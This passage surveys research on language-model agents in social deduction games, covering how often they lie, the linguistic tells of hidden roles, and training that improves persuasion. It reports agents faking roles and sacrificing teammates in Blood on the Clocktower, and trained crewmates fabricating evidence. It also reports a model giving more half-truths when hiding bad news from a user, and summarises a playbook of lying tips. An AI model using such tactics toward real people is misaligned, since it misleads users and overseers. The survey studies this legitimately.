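The other players voted out the impostor after 75.2% of meetings in which the impostor had told a checkable lie. The rate was 86.8% when GPT-5.5 played the honest side and 58.4% when Claude Opus 4.7 did. The lies may not have caused these votes, since players often had better evidence and Yuan and colleagues give no comparable rate for meetings without lies by the impostor. In 45.0% of accusations, the accuser had seen something that supported the charge. Another 43.4% followed an earlier accusation of the same player in that meeting, and 11.5% had neither kind of support.

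Gemini 3.1 Pro lied most, making false claims 24.5% of the time as the impostor, and won 32.2% of those games, while Claude Opus 4.7 made false claims 19.8% of the time and won 13.3%. Three models are too few to show whether models that lie more win more or less often.

### Differences in wording

An impostor can also mislead without saying anything false. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us with the open model Llama 3.2. Each game had four to eight players, who could each speak three times per meeting. Gemini labeled nearly 35,000 statements by purpose and by type of deception.

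Suggestions and requests, such as proposing that everyone check a certain room, made up 98% of statements. Impostors made factual claims, including alibis and denials, in 1.7% of their statements, compared with 0.5% for honest players. The difference is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but it would help a listener very little because the claims are so rare. Games averaged about 32 statements across all players, so most impostors would finish a game without making one.

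Of the statements labeled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads without being false. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. The published categories don't include one for honest remarks, so some of the statements labeled equivocation may be vague but harmless.

Neither equivocation nor any other type of deception predicted who won. Games with more ejections contained more equivocation, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that these games have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind. Honest players won more often when they voted more people out, but not when they held more discussions or spoke at greater length.

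In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for finer differences in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models. Each game had 12 players, including three ordinary wolves, four ordinary villagers and several special roles. The researchers compared only ordinary wolves (1,394 statements) with ordinary villagers (1,791 statements), because special roles also affect how players talk. A seer, for example, reports inspections and so talks differently from a villager, although both are on the good side.

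They counted words from 12 categories, such as certainty or aggression, and fitted this formula to each category:

score = *a* + *β* × *W* + *λ* × *L* + error.

The score is the number of matches per 100 words, *a* is the usual level for the model that wrote the statement, *W* is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a villager, and *L* is the statement's length. The number of interest, *β*, is the difference between wolves and villagers after adjusting for model and length. Without this adjustment, a model with an unusual style that happened to play the wolf more often could create a false difference.

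| Type of word | Difference between wolves and villagers (*β*) |
|---|---|
| References to other players | +0.147 |
| Emotional intensity | +0.139 |
| Certainty | +0.074 |
| Uncertainty | +0.072 |
| Hedging | +0.059 |
| References to oneself | +0.036 |
| Aggression | −0.122 |

Wolves used both more certainty words and more uncertainty words than villagers, so they were not simply more confident or more evasive. Differences in negation, defensiveness and game vocabulary could be due to chance.

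The emotional difference came almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"). Without it, the figure dropped from 0.139 to 0.002. The word did not always express feeling. One wolf used it to argue that two matching inspection reports were "too much of a coincidence."

All these differences are small. A difference of 0.074 means about one extra match per 1,350 words. Players made about three statements each per game, and the platform cut statements off at 240 characters, so no player could say enough in an average game for such a difference to show.

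Reading whole statements revealed more about hidden roles than counting words did. Three Chinese speakers who knew the game rated 392 statements from 0 to 3 on several scales, without knowing the agents' roles. Wolves scored 0.42 points higher for explaining themselves more than necessary and 0.32 points higher for presenting themselves as reliable or fair. They also scored higher for talking about themselves and for emotional emphasis. The raters found no clear difference in unfounded confidence, even though wolves used more words that express certainty.

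Five language models also classified speakers as wolves or villagers from one statement at a time, after seeing two examples of each. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppose Ruth could judge Karl as accurately as the best of these models, and was equally likely to be wrong about wolves and villagers. On the first morning of the example game, she gives Karl a 40% chance of being a werewolf. A verdict of "wolf" would raise that to about 61%.

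Cui and colleagues also tested whether the role in the prompt alone can change an agent's language. They had six models write a statement for each of 200 moments from real games, keeping the public conversation the same across versions of each moment. In one version the model was a villager speaking normally, and in another it was a wolf told to speak as a villager. The wolf versions contained 0.164 more words of certainty per 100 words than the villager versions, a larger difference than in the real games. The test changed both the role and the instruction about how to speak, so it can't show which of them mattered.

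The researchers didn't check whether any statement was true, so none of this is direct evidence of lying. They also had no games between humans for comparison, so the patterns may not be specific to language models.

### Honest players who look guilty

The Seer and the Doctor hide their roles, as the Werewolves do, so listeners may notice that a player is holding back without being able to tell why.

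In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf, each with four villagers, two werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive. Every other player recorded whether they thought it was deceptive and rated their suspicion of the speaker from 0 to 1. A running score combined 70% of the newest rating with 30% of the previous score, so suspicion could build up or fade.

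| Speaker's role | Average suspicion from others | Share of observers who thought the statement deceptive | Statements the speaker marked as deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 53.3% | 60.1% | 76% |
| Seer | 55.1% | 61.8% | 74% |
| Doctor | 60.8% | 60.5% | 69% |
| Villager | 47.9% | 49.8% | 71% |

The other players suspected Seers slightly more than werewolves, and Doctors most of all. Among villagers alone, average suspicion at the end of the game was 46.0% for werewolves and 53.7% for Seers. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to how cautiously Seers and Doctors speak. Suspicion of the Seer averaged 57.2% before the Seer revealed any results and 48.5% afterwards. If that difference is real, keeping quiet makes the village more suspicious of the Seer, which adds to the Seer's dilemma.

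In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, one of the programs trained to sort statements by role could tell the wolf side from ordinary villagers 88.1% of the time. It did slightly better, at 89.8%, when telling the good side's special roles from ordinary villagers. Both figures are probably inflated because statements from the same game could appear in both training and testing. Even so, a program that seems to detect wolves may only be detecting players who don't talk like ordinary villagers.

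The figures in *WOLF* are inconsistent, so its results should be treated with caution. In its summary, *WOLF* reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of werewolf turns, but its table of roles covers 324 statements and implies 76%. With only 324 statements, differences of two or three points between roles mean little. In a separate analysis, suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to 62% during the game, while suspicion of villagers and Doctors stayed near 45%. The 45% figure doesn't fit the average of 60.8% for Doctors.

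The speakers' own labels are also unreliable as ground truth. Villagers marked 71% of their statements as deceptive, almost as large a share as werewolves did, apparently because they counted caution as deception. By the published counts, observers' judgments matched these labels 57% of the time, whereas calling every statement deceptive would have matched them 72% of the time.

### An outside reader compares agents with humans

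Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, asked whether agents hide their roles better than people do. They ran 35 games of Mafia with ten GPT-4o agents, two of them mafia, and let the agents choose when to speak. They compared these with 28 games between people recruited online. GPT-4 Turbo read the public part of each game, without the lines that revealed the roles of players who were voted out, and named two suspects.

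The model read each game several times, first up to the end of day one, then up to the end of day two, and so on. The table shows how often it named at least one mafia member.

| Transcript up to | Games between agents | Games between humans |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% |
| All readings | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

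Both mafia members were named in 8.1% of readings of agent games and 12.6% of readings of human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that the agents deceive better than humans.

The evidence for this is weak. It comes from 111 readings of agent games and 87 of human games. Even if all the readings were independent, a gap like the one between 52% and 59% would arise by chance more than one time in three. Repeated readings of the same game are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The order also reverses on day four, although only nine agent games and eight human games lasted that long.

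The agents' transcripts are also nearly 70 times as long as the humans', at about 29,500 words per game compared with 430, so the model had far more text to search for the mafia. Kao et al. argue that length wasn't the problem, because the model did better when it read more days. But it would have improved even if it had learned nothing from the extra conversation, because the mafia don't kill their own members, so everyone who dies at night is innocent. By the fourth day of a ten-player game, three players have normally died this way, and choosing two of the remaining seven at random would find at least one mafia member 52% of the time. The random baseline in the table is instead based on choosing from all ten.

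A fairer test would give both groups the same word limit per message. People could also read the transcripts, in case GPT-4 Turbo is better or worse at judging the style of a closely related model.

### Why a leak may not lose the game

An outside reader may be able to identify a werewolf that the other players don't suspect, and a werewolf they do suspect may still win.

An outside reader has the whole public conversation and can take time to compare it with hundreds of others. Ruth has to decide during the game, while the werewolves are trying to influence her, so she may miss a pattern that a program would find. But players can know things that are not in the public conversation. Ana inspected Karl and knows that he is a werewolf, even if everything he says sounds innocent.

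An agent that suspects a player will vote against them only if it suspects everyone else less. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 45% chance that Karl is a werewolf and a 50% chance that Ana is. Karl's 45% is above the 40% that a blind guess would give him, but Ruth votes for Ana. In the *WOLF* games, werewolves attracted more suspicion than villagers but still won 70 of 100 games. The village won 10, and the other 20 ended without a winner.

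Win rates alone don't prove whether agents' statements gave away their hidden roles. A werewolf can be voted out and still win if its partner survives. In Among Us, an impostor can lose without arousing any suspicion, because the honest players can also win by finishing their tasks.

Researchers could measure all of this in the same games by asking every player for their suspicions just before each vote, giving an outside reader the same public statements, and then recording the vote and the winner. That would show how many leaks players miss and how many of the leaks they notice change the result.

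### Blood on the Clocktower: a true accusation from a false Investigator

More recent games show that an agent can use its teammate's exposure to protect itself. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published results from Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated game similar to Werewolf. A Demon leads the evil team and kills somebody each night, and the players vote each day on whom to execute. Every player has a role with its own effect on the game, and players can talk in private.

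Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ranked the models through 386 games in which one model played the whole good team and another played the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By the Elo formula given earlier, GPT-6 Astra would win about 92% of games between them.

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil roles and Claude Opus 5.5 played the good ones. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. Its teammate the Baron, whose power didn't depend on staying alive, told it in private, "I'm expendable," and suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon did, and the good team executed the Baron. The Undertaker, a good player who learns the roles of executed players, then announced that the accusation was correct. The Demon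 became the most trusted player and survived to win.

The accusation was true. The Demon lied only about its own role and how it had obtained the information, so a program that compared the accusation with the facts, as in *QUACK*, would have found nothing wrong. Good players had reason to believe the Demon if evil players rarely give up a teammate. Giving up the Baron did the evil team little harm here, because the Baron's ability had already taken effect.

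Earlier agents also sacrificed partners, but less ambitiously. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a werewolf voted against its partner after the Seer accused that partner and many players became suspicious. The Clocktower agents started the accusation themselves and planned what it would achieve. By contrast, Huang and Xiao's mafia members never pretended to be the detective.

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. The good team had found the Demon, but an evil teammate would secretly inherit the role if the Demon died. That teammate worked this out in her private reasoning and noted that the town would have no way of knowing. In public, she joined the call to execute the Demon and suggested that, if the game continued afterwards, they execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. His claim was true, and executing the Saint immediately loses the game for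 the good team, but he was so sure of the Demon's guilt that he agreed.

The GPT-3.5 agents sometimes told the other players their private reasoning. In this case, the agent's private reasoning and public statement had opposite purposes, and the agent kept them separate while planning a day ahead.

These games show that current models can sustain a false identity over several days and adapt it to new information. Patel chose them as striking examples, so they don't show how often such plans succeed. The Elo gap doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is the better liar either, because the rating combines its games as good and as evil. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the project, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were nearly equal at lying, and that OpenAI's advantage was on the good side, where its models were more skeptical of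 isolated evidence. According to Blanco, the project's website has published 538 games with every player's reasoning, so other researchers could count how many false identities survived and identify what exposed the rest.

Private conversation lets players on both teams share information without the whole group hearing it. In the Werewolf and Mafia games described earlier, the hidden players had to plan at night or without speaking. In Clocktower, the Baron could propose his own execution during the game without leaving a public trace. Someone reading only the public statements would see a successful Investigator, while someone who also read the whispers would know that the Baron had proposed the execution himself. Good players can also reveal a role to one person they trust instead of the whole group, but that person may be evil and would then learn the role before anyone else.

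Patel ran no games without discussion, so the results don't show whether discussion helped or hurt the good team. Public discussion and private whispers may help different teams, so comparing games with both against silent games wouldn't be enough. An experimenter would have to play the same deals with both, with only public discussion, with only whispers and with neither.

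## Training agents to speak and listen better

In the Werewolf games of He and colleagues, discussion helped villages run by strong models far more than villages run by weak ones. Weak models might therefore benefit more from discussion if they learned to speak and listen better. Researchers have tried to teach them through training, which changes the model, and through written advice, which changes only the prompt.

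None of the experiments below reruns the trained agents' full games without discussion, so it is unclear whether agents that win more after training have learned to talk better or to move or vote better. Changes in what agents say and believe are therefore as informative as their win rates.

### Rewards for listening and speaking

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play a text game modeled on Among Us. Four crewmates and one impostor move around a grid of rooms. The crewmates have tasks to finish and can't see what happens around them while they work. When a player reports a body, each survivor speaks twice, in at most 20 tokens each time, and then everyone votes. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the impostor.

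The agents ran on RWKV, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a reward, but these agents can learn little if they are rewarded only for winning. A crewmate can vote correctly and still lose because the others did not, and the final result gives almost no information about whether a particular message helped.

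Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals based on the crewmates' beliefs. Before the discussion and after every message, the program asks each living crewmate whom they would vote for and records the probability that the model gives each answer. The answers have no effect on the game. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that crewmate *i* gives to the real impostor. For listening, training minimizes

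−log *p*ᵢ.

This penalty is 1.39 if the crewmate gives the real impostor a probability of 25% and 0.22 if it gives 80%. Training therefore teaches the crewmate to be more certain of the right answer. The program stores the impostor's identity, so the method needs no examples of human play.

For speaking, the program adds up the probabilities of all living crewmates, *B* = Σ *p*ᵢ, and rewards the crewmate who has just spoken with

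*r* = *B*(after the message) − *B*(before the message).

Suppose three crewmates suspect the real impostor with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%, which add up to a *B* of 1.2. If a message raises these to 60%, 50% and 70%, *B* becomes 1.8 and the speaker gets a reward of 0.6. A message that makes an innocent player look guilty usually lowers *B*, which gives the speaker a negative reward.

Crewmates rewarded for both signals as well as for winning won twice as often as those rewarded only for winning. They also won more than three times as often as an untrained RWKV model with 7 billion parameters, which won less than 20% of its games. But the impostor in these tests was trained only to listen as a crewmate, so it had no practice at deceiving.

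Adding the listening signal raised the win rate sharply, and adding the speaking reward raised it only a little further. Crewmates who had learned to identify the impostor tended to share their suspicions even without a reward for speaking. Models trained only on wins soon voted for every player with equal probability, even if they had first been trained to listen.

"Listening" is a slightly misleading name, though, because the program also prompts crewmates for a guess before anyone has spoken. Training on that first guess teaches them to draw conclusions from what they saw, such as a murder in the same room, so some of the gain may not come from discussion.

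### What the crewmates learned to say

Untrained crewmates often rambled or invented a wider story around the game. Trained crewmates accused a player directly and offered evidence, for example by reporting that Green was leaving the room where the body was. Just naming a player made the others more likely to vote against that player.

The crewmates also made up evidence. The speaking reward depends only on whether beliefs move toward the real impostor, so an invented sighting gets the same reward as a true one if it points at the right person. Sarkar and colleagues consider this a danger outside the game and suggest training for truthfulness in future work.

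When the researchers trained all the crewmates together, the crewmates sometimes learned to say nothing. Only the impostor then spoke, and everyone voted the speaker out. The crewmates won nearly every game this way at first, but an impostor could defeat the convention by staying silent too. To prevent such conventions, the researchers kept one crewmate's model fixed, so that the others had to work with a partner that didn't adapt to them.

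Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors against these crewmates. They reversed the speaking reward, so impostors earned more by lowering *B*. After each side had trained against the other for several rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The impostors learned to accuse someone else in the crewmates' style. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the impostor.

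### Persuasion without a reward for truth

Zhang and colleagues reward a speaker for getting the intended reply, whether or not that reply brings anyone closer to the truth, so either side can use their method.

A large model first drafts a statement and lists three replies it would like from the next player and three it would not. A smaller model then rewrites the draft. During training, a third model, which knows the next player's role, estimates how likely each reply has become. The reward is

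Σ log *P*(wanted reply) − Σ log *P*(unwanted reply).

This trained model rewrites what agents say, whereas the trained program in *Learning to Discuss Strategically* only chose a tactic. The table compares teams of ordinary agents with teams whose statements the model rewrote. Each figure comes from 50 games against ordinary agents.

| Game | Majority side wins, before and after | Minority side wins, before and after |
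|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 18% → 52% | 80% → 88% |
| Avalon | 72% → 72% | 16% → 50% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | 56% → 76% | 40% → 46% |

The two 34-point gains are far too large to be luck. They went to the two teams that had been losing most often: the village, which is the majority in Werewolf, and the evil side, which is the minority in Avalon. So persuasion training doesn't favor the majority or the minority in general.

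In Werewolf, the village seems to need several persuasive speakers. When Zhang and colleagues filled each seat at random from a pool of different agents, the rewriting raised the village's win rate only from 17.5% to 22.6%. In Avalon, it still raised evil players' win rate from 16.0% to 30.9% in such mixed games.

The rewritten statements were also longer, which the researchers attribute to added rhetorical detail.

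### Training on wins alone

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* describes training Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on three of SOCIALGYM's games: Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. In Insider, players find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, then try to identify the one player who knew it from the start. The training used no rewards for beliefs or persuasion.

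The model first learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to imitate the winning side's turns in 292 games won by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. It then trained with reinforcement learning in games where it took one seat, fixed copies of the fine-tuned model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the opposing team.

The researchers repeated each deal eight times and scored each result against the average for that deal. If the model won six of the eight games, a win scored only +0.58 and a loss −1.73, because winning an easy deal is weak evidence of good play.

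| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins in the three training games | Wins in three other games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | 39% |
| Untrained, with written advice from GPT-5 | 42% | 43% |
| After imitation | 57% | 40% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% |

Each figure comes from 360 games against Gemma-3-27B, with Qwen3-4B controlling a whole team. The other three games were Spyfall, The Resistance and The Chameleon. Imitation helped only in the games the model had practiced, while reinforcement learning also helped in games it had not practiced.

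The 54% is probably too high an estimate of the method's usual result, because the researchers reported the saved version of the model that did best in the other three games. When they repeated the training, the model again won 81% of the training games but only 38% of the others at the same point in training. Ten further runs, with half as many games per update, averaged 75% and 46%. The usual gain from reinforcement learning in unfamiliar games may therefore be closer to 6 points than to 15.

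### More revealing, but not always more discreet

The table shows how Qwen3-4B's behavior changed. Another language model labeled most of the statements, and the researchers checked a small sample by hand.

| Behavior | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's votes that hit a hidden player, training games | 41% | 63% | 82% |
| Majority's votes that hit a hidden player, other games | 38% | 47% | 64% |
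| Majority's statements that call for a vote | 2% | 8% | 32% |
| Hidden player accuses someone it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% |
| Hidden player states a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% |
| Statement nearly copies an earlier one | 19% | 19% | 43% |

Players on the majority side became more open. Seers announced an inspection in 35% of their speeches after imitation and in 63% after reinforcement learning. Every villager voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games (62%), up from 15, and the village won 36 of those 37. The 62% is not far below the 70% that a village could expect from following a competent Seer.

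Much of this agreement came from copying. In one game, the Seer said she had inspected Donald and found him innocent, then accused two other players of pushing for Shirley's removal. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the accusation word for word, so Shirley referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf.

Copying the first speaker hurt the town players in Huang and Xiao's games, where that speaker usually knew nothing. Copying works better when the speaker is a Seer, but a werewolf might exploit this habit by falsely claiming to be one.

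Training had mixed effects on how well agents kept secrets. In The Chameleon, imitation cut the share of the majority's statements that named the secret word from 90% to 28%. But reinforcement learning raised the share of the majority's clues that gave the word itself from 5% to 20%, and this share rose in all ten further runs. In one deal, the secret word was handball. The imitation-trained members said "net" and "court," and the chameleon guessed basketball. After reinforcement learning, a member described a "team sport where you use your hands to pass and shoot."

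None of the three training games lets a caught opponent win by guessing a secret word, which may be why the model did not learn to be vague. But in Spyfall, the rate at which the majority named the location fell from 14% to 8% after reinforcement learning, so openness in the training games did not make the model careless in every game.

Hidden players told fewer outright lies but cast suspicion on innocent players more often. Such accusations are safer than false alibis because the game record can't disprove them. The model behaved similarly in a separate test where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news from a user. Outright lies fell from 47% of conversations after imitation to 31% after further reinforcement learning, but half-truths rose from 27% to 45%. Fully truthful conversations did not become clearly more common.

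More training eventually made the model worse at unfamiliar games. After 240 updates instead of 180, it won 86% of the training games but only 45% of the unfamiliar ones. Caught chameleons guessed the word 37% of the time, down from 92%.

### Better inference or familiar opponents?

The researchers also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played against in training, to see whether it had only adapted to Gemma. The table compares results before and after reinforcement learning for all six games.

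| Side played by Qwen3-4B | Against Gemma-3-27B | Against Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 44% → 61% | 41% → 57% |
| Minority | 52% → 74% | 38% → 38% |

The majority side improved about as much against the new opponent as against the old one, so its members had learned something that doesn't depend on Gemma's weaknesses. This could be better inference, clearer reports or better coordination. The minority side's gain disappeared entirely against the new opponent, which suggests that it had learned what Gemma would believe rather than how to conceal a role in general.

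However, all members of the tested team ran on the same trained model. Villagers that share a model agree easily, and they might do less well with teammates that behave differently.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* provides more direct evidence on inference and persuasion. Training that rewarded only wins gave unstable results in its six games. In Werewolf, for example, the average reward peaked at 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended at 0.38. Training may have been easier for Qwen3-4B in the other project because the model had already learned to imitate winning play.

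The clearest exception was the Assassin in Avalon, which improved steadily when trained on wins alone. It learned to say very little, often just agreeing briefly with the others, and to focus on identifying Merlin, so it benefited from discussion mainly by listening.

The researchers then rewarded inference and persuasion directly. In one test, agents voted on an Avalon team before and after hearing a statement from the agent in training, so the change in their votes measured the statement's effect. During training, the share of final results that matched the speaker's aim rose by 11 to 21 percentage points across all five models tested.

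Persuasion could backfire when agents were bad at working out the hidden roles, because an agent that persuades its teammates to vote for the wrong player does more harm than one they ignore. In a test that changed only the prompt, villages run by Qwen3-4B won 21% of Werewolf games with ordinary instructions. They won 30% when the prompt asked agents to work out the hidden roles, 12% when it asked them to plan how to influence others, and 34% when it asked for both.

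Agents trained on both rewards also won 72% to 96% of their nine-player Werewolf games on the village side against nine different opponents. Like the Qwen3-4B results, this suggests that majority-side skills can carry over to unfamiliar models.

### Written advice from practice and from the rules

Written advice takes far fewer resources than training. For example, a strategy playbook raised the win rate of GPT-5-mini's werewolves from 37% to 67% in self-play. GPT-5-mini wrote the playbook after reading the full records of its practice games, including all the hidden roles. He et al. added it to the prompt of every agent on one side and left the other side's prompts unchanged.

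With 60 games per condition, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 experiments. The village's increase from 63% to 72% with the same playbook could easily be chance.

According to the playbook, players should establish a consistent persona before they start lying and repeat the same explanation whenever someone questions them. They should also make narrow false claims, such as a single night's inspection result, rather than tell a broad story that would be harder to maintain.

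The werewolves' gain may depend on how these particular opponents play. GPT-5-mini played the villagers in both the practice games and the test, and He and colleagues did not try the playbook against another model. Playbooks for Spyfall and The Resistance made little difference, and pooling experience from several games produced no clear average gain. Further practice and revision didn't help the werewolves either. They won 47%, 55% and 50% of their games with the next three versions of the playbook.

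In these tests, only one side had a playbook. In Huang and Xiao's Mafia games, agents on both sides inherited notes from earlier games, and town players became worse at finding the mafia.

He and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini write playbooks from the rules alone, then criticize and revise the playbooks twice without playing. In Werewolf, this advice lowered the win rate of whichever side used it, from 63% to 40% for the village and from 37% to 18% for the werewolves.

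They trace the damage to the playbook's advice to cast "probe votes," announcing a vote against someone to see who defends them. In a six-player game, the first vote often decides the winner, so it is too important for the village to use as an experiment. Villagers with the playbook cast 48% of their votes against a werewolf, compared with 68% without it. Werewolves with the playbook called for probe votes on the first day in 95% of games. This seems to have made them look guilty, since villagers cast 82% of their votes against them.

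The rules-only playbook for The Resistance required both spies to sabotage every mission they were on together. The second fail card gains them nothing and helps expose them. If the team has two members, everyone learns that both are spies. If it has three, the loyal member learns who the spies are and that the two players who stayed behind are loyal. With this playbook, both spies sabotaged the same mission 38 times and won one of 60 games. Without it, they did so 15 times and won a third of their games.

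Qwen3-32B also wrote playbooks from the rules alone. They contained neither instruction, and its results showed no clear change.
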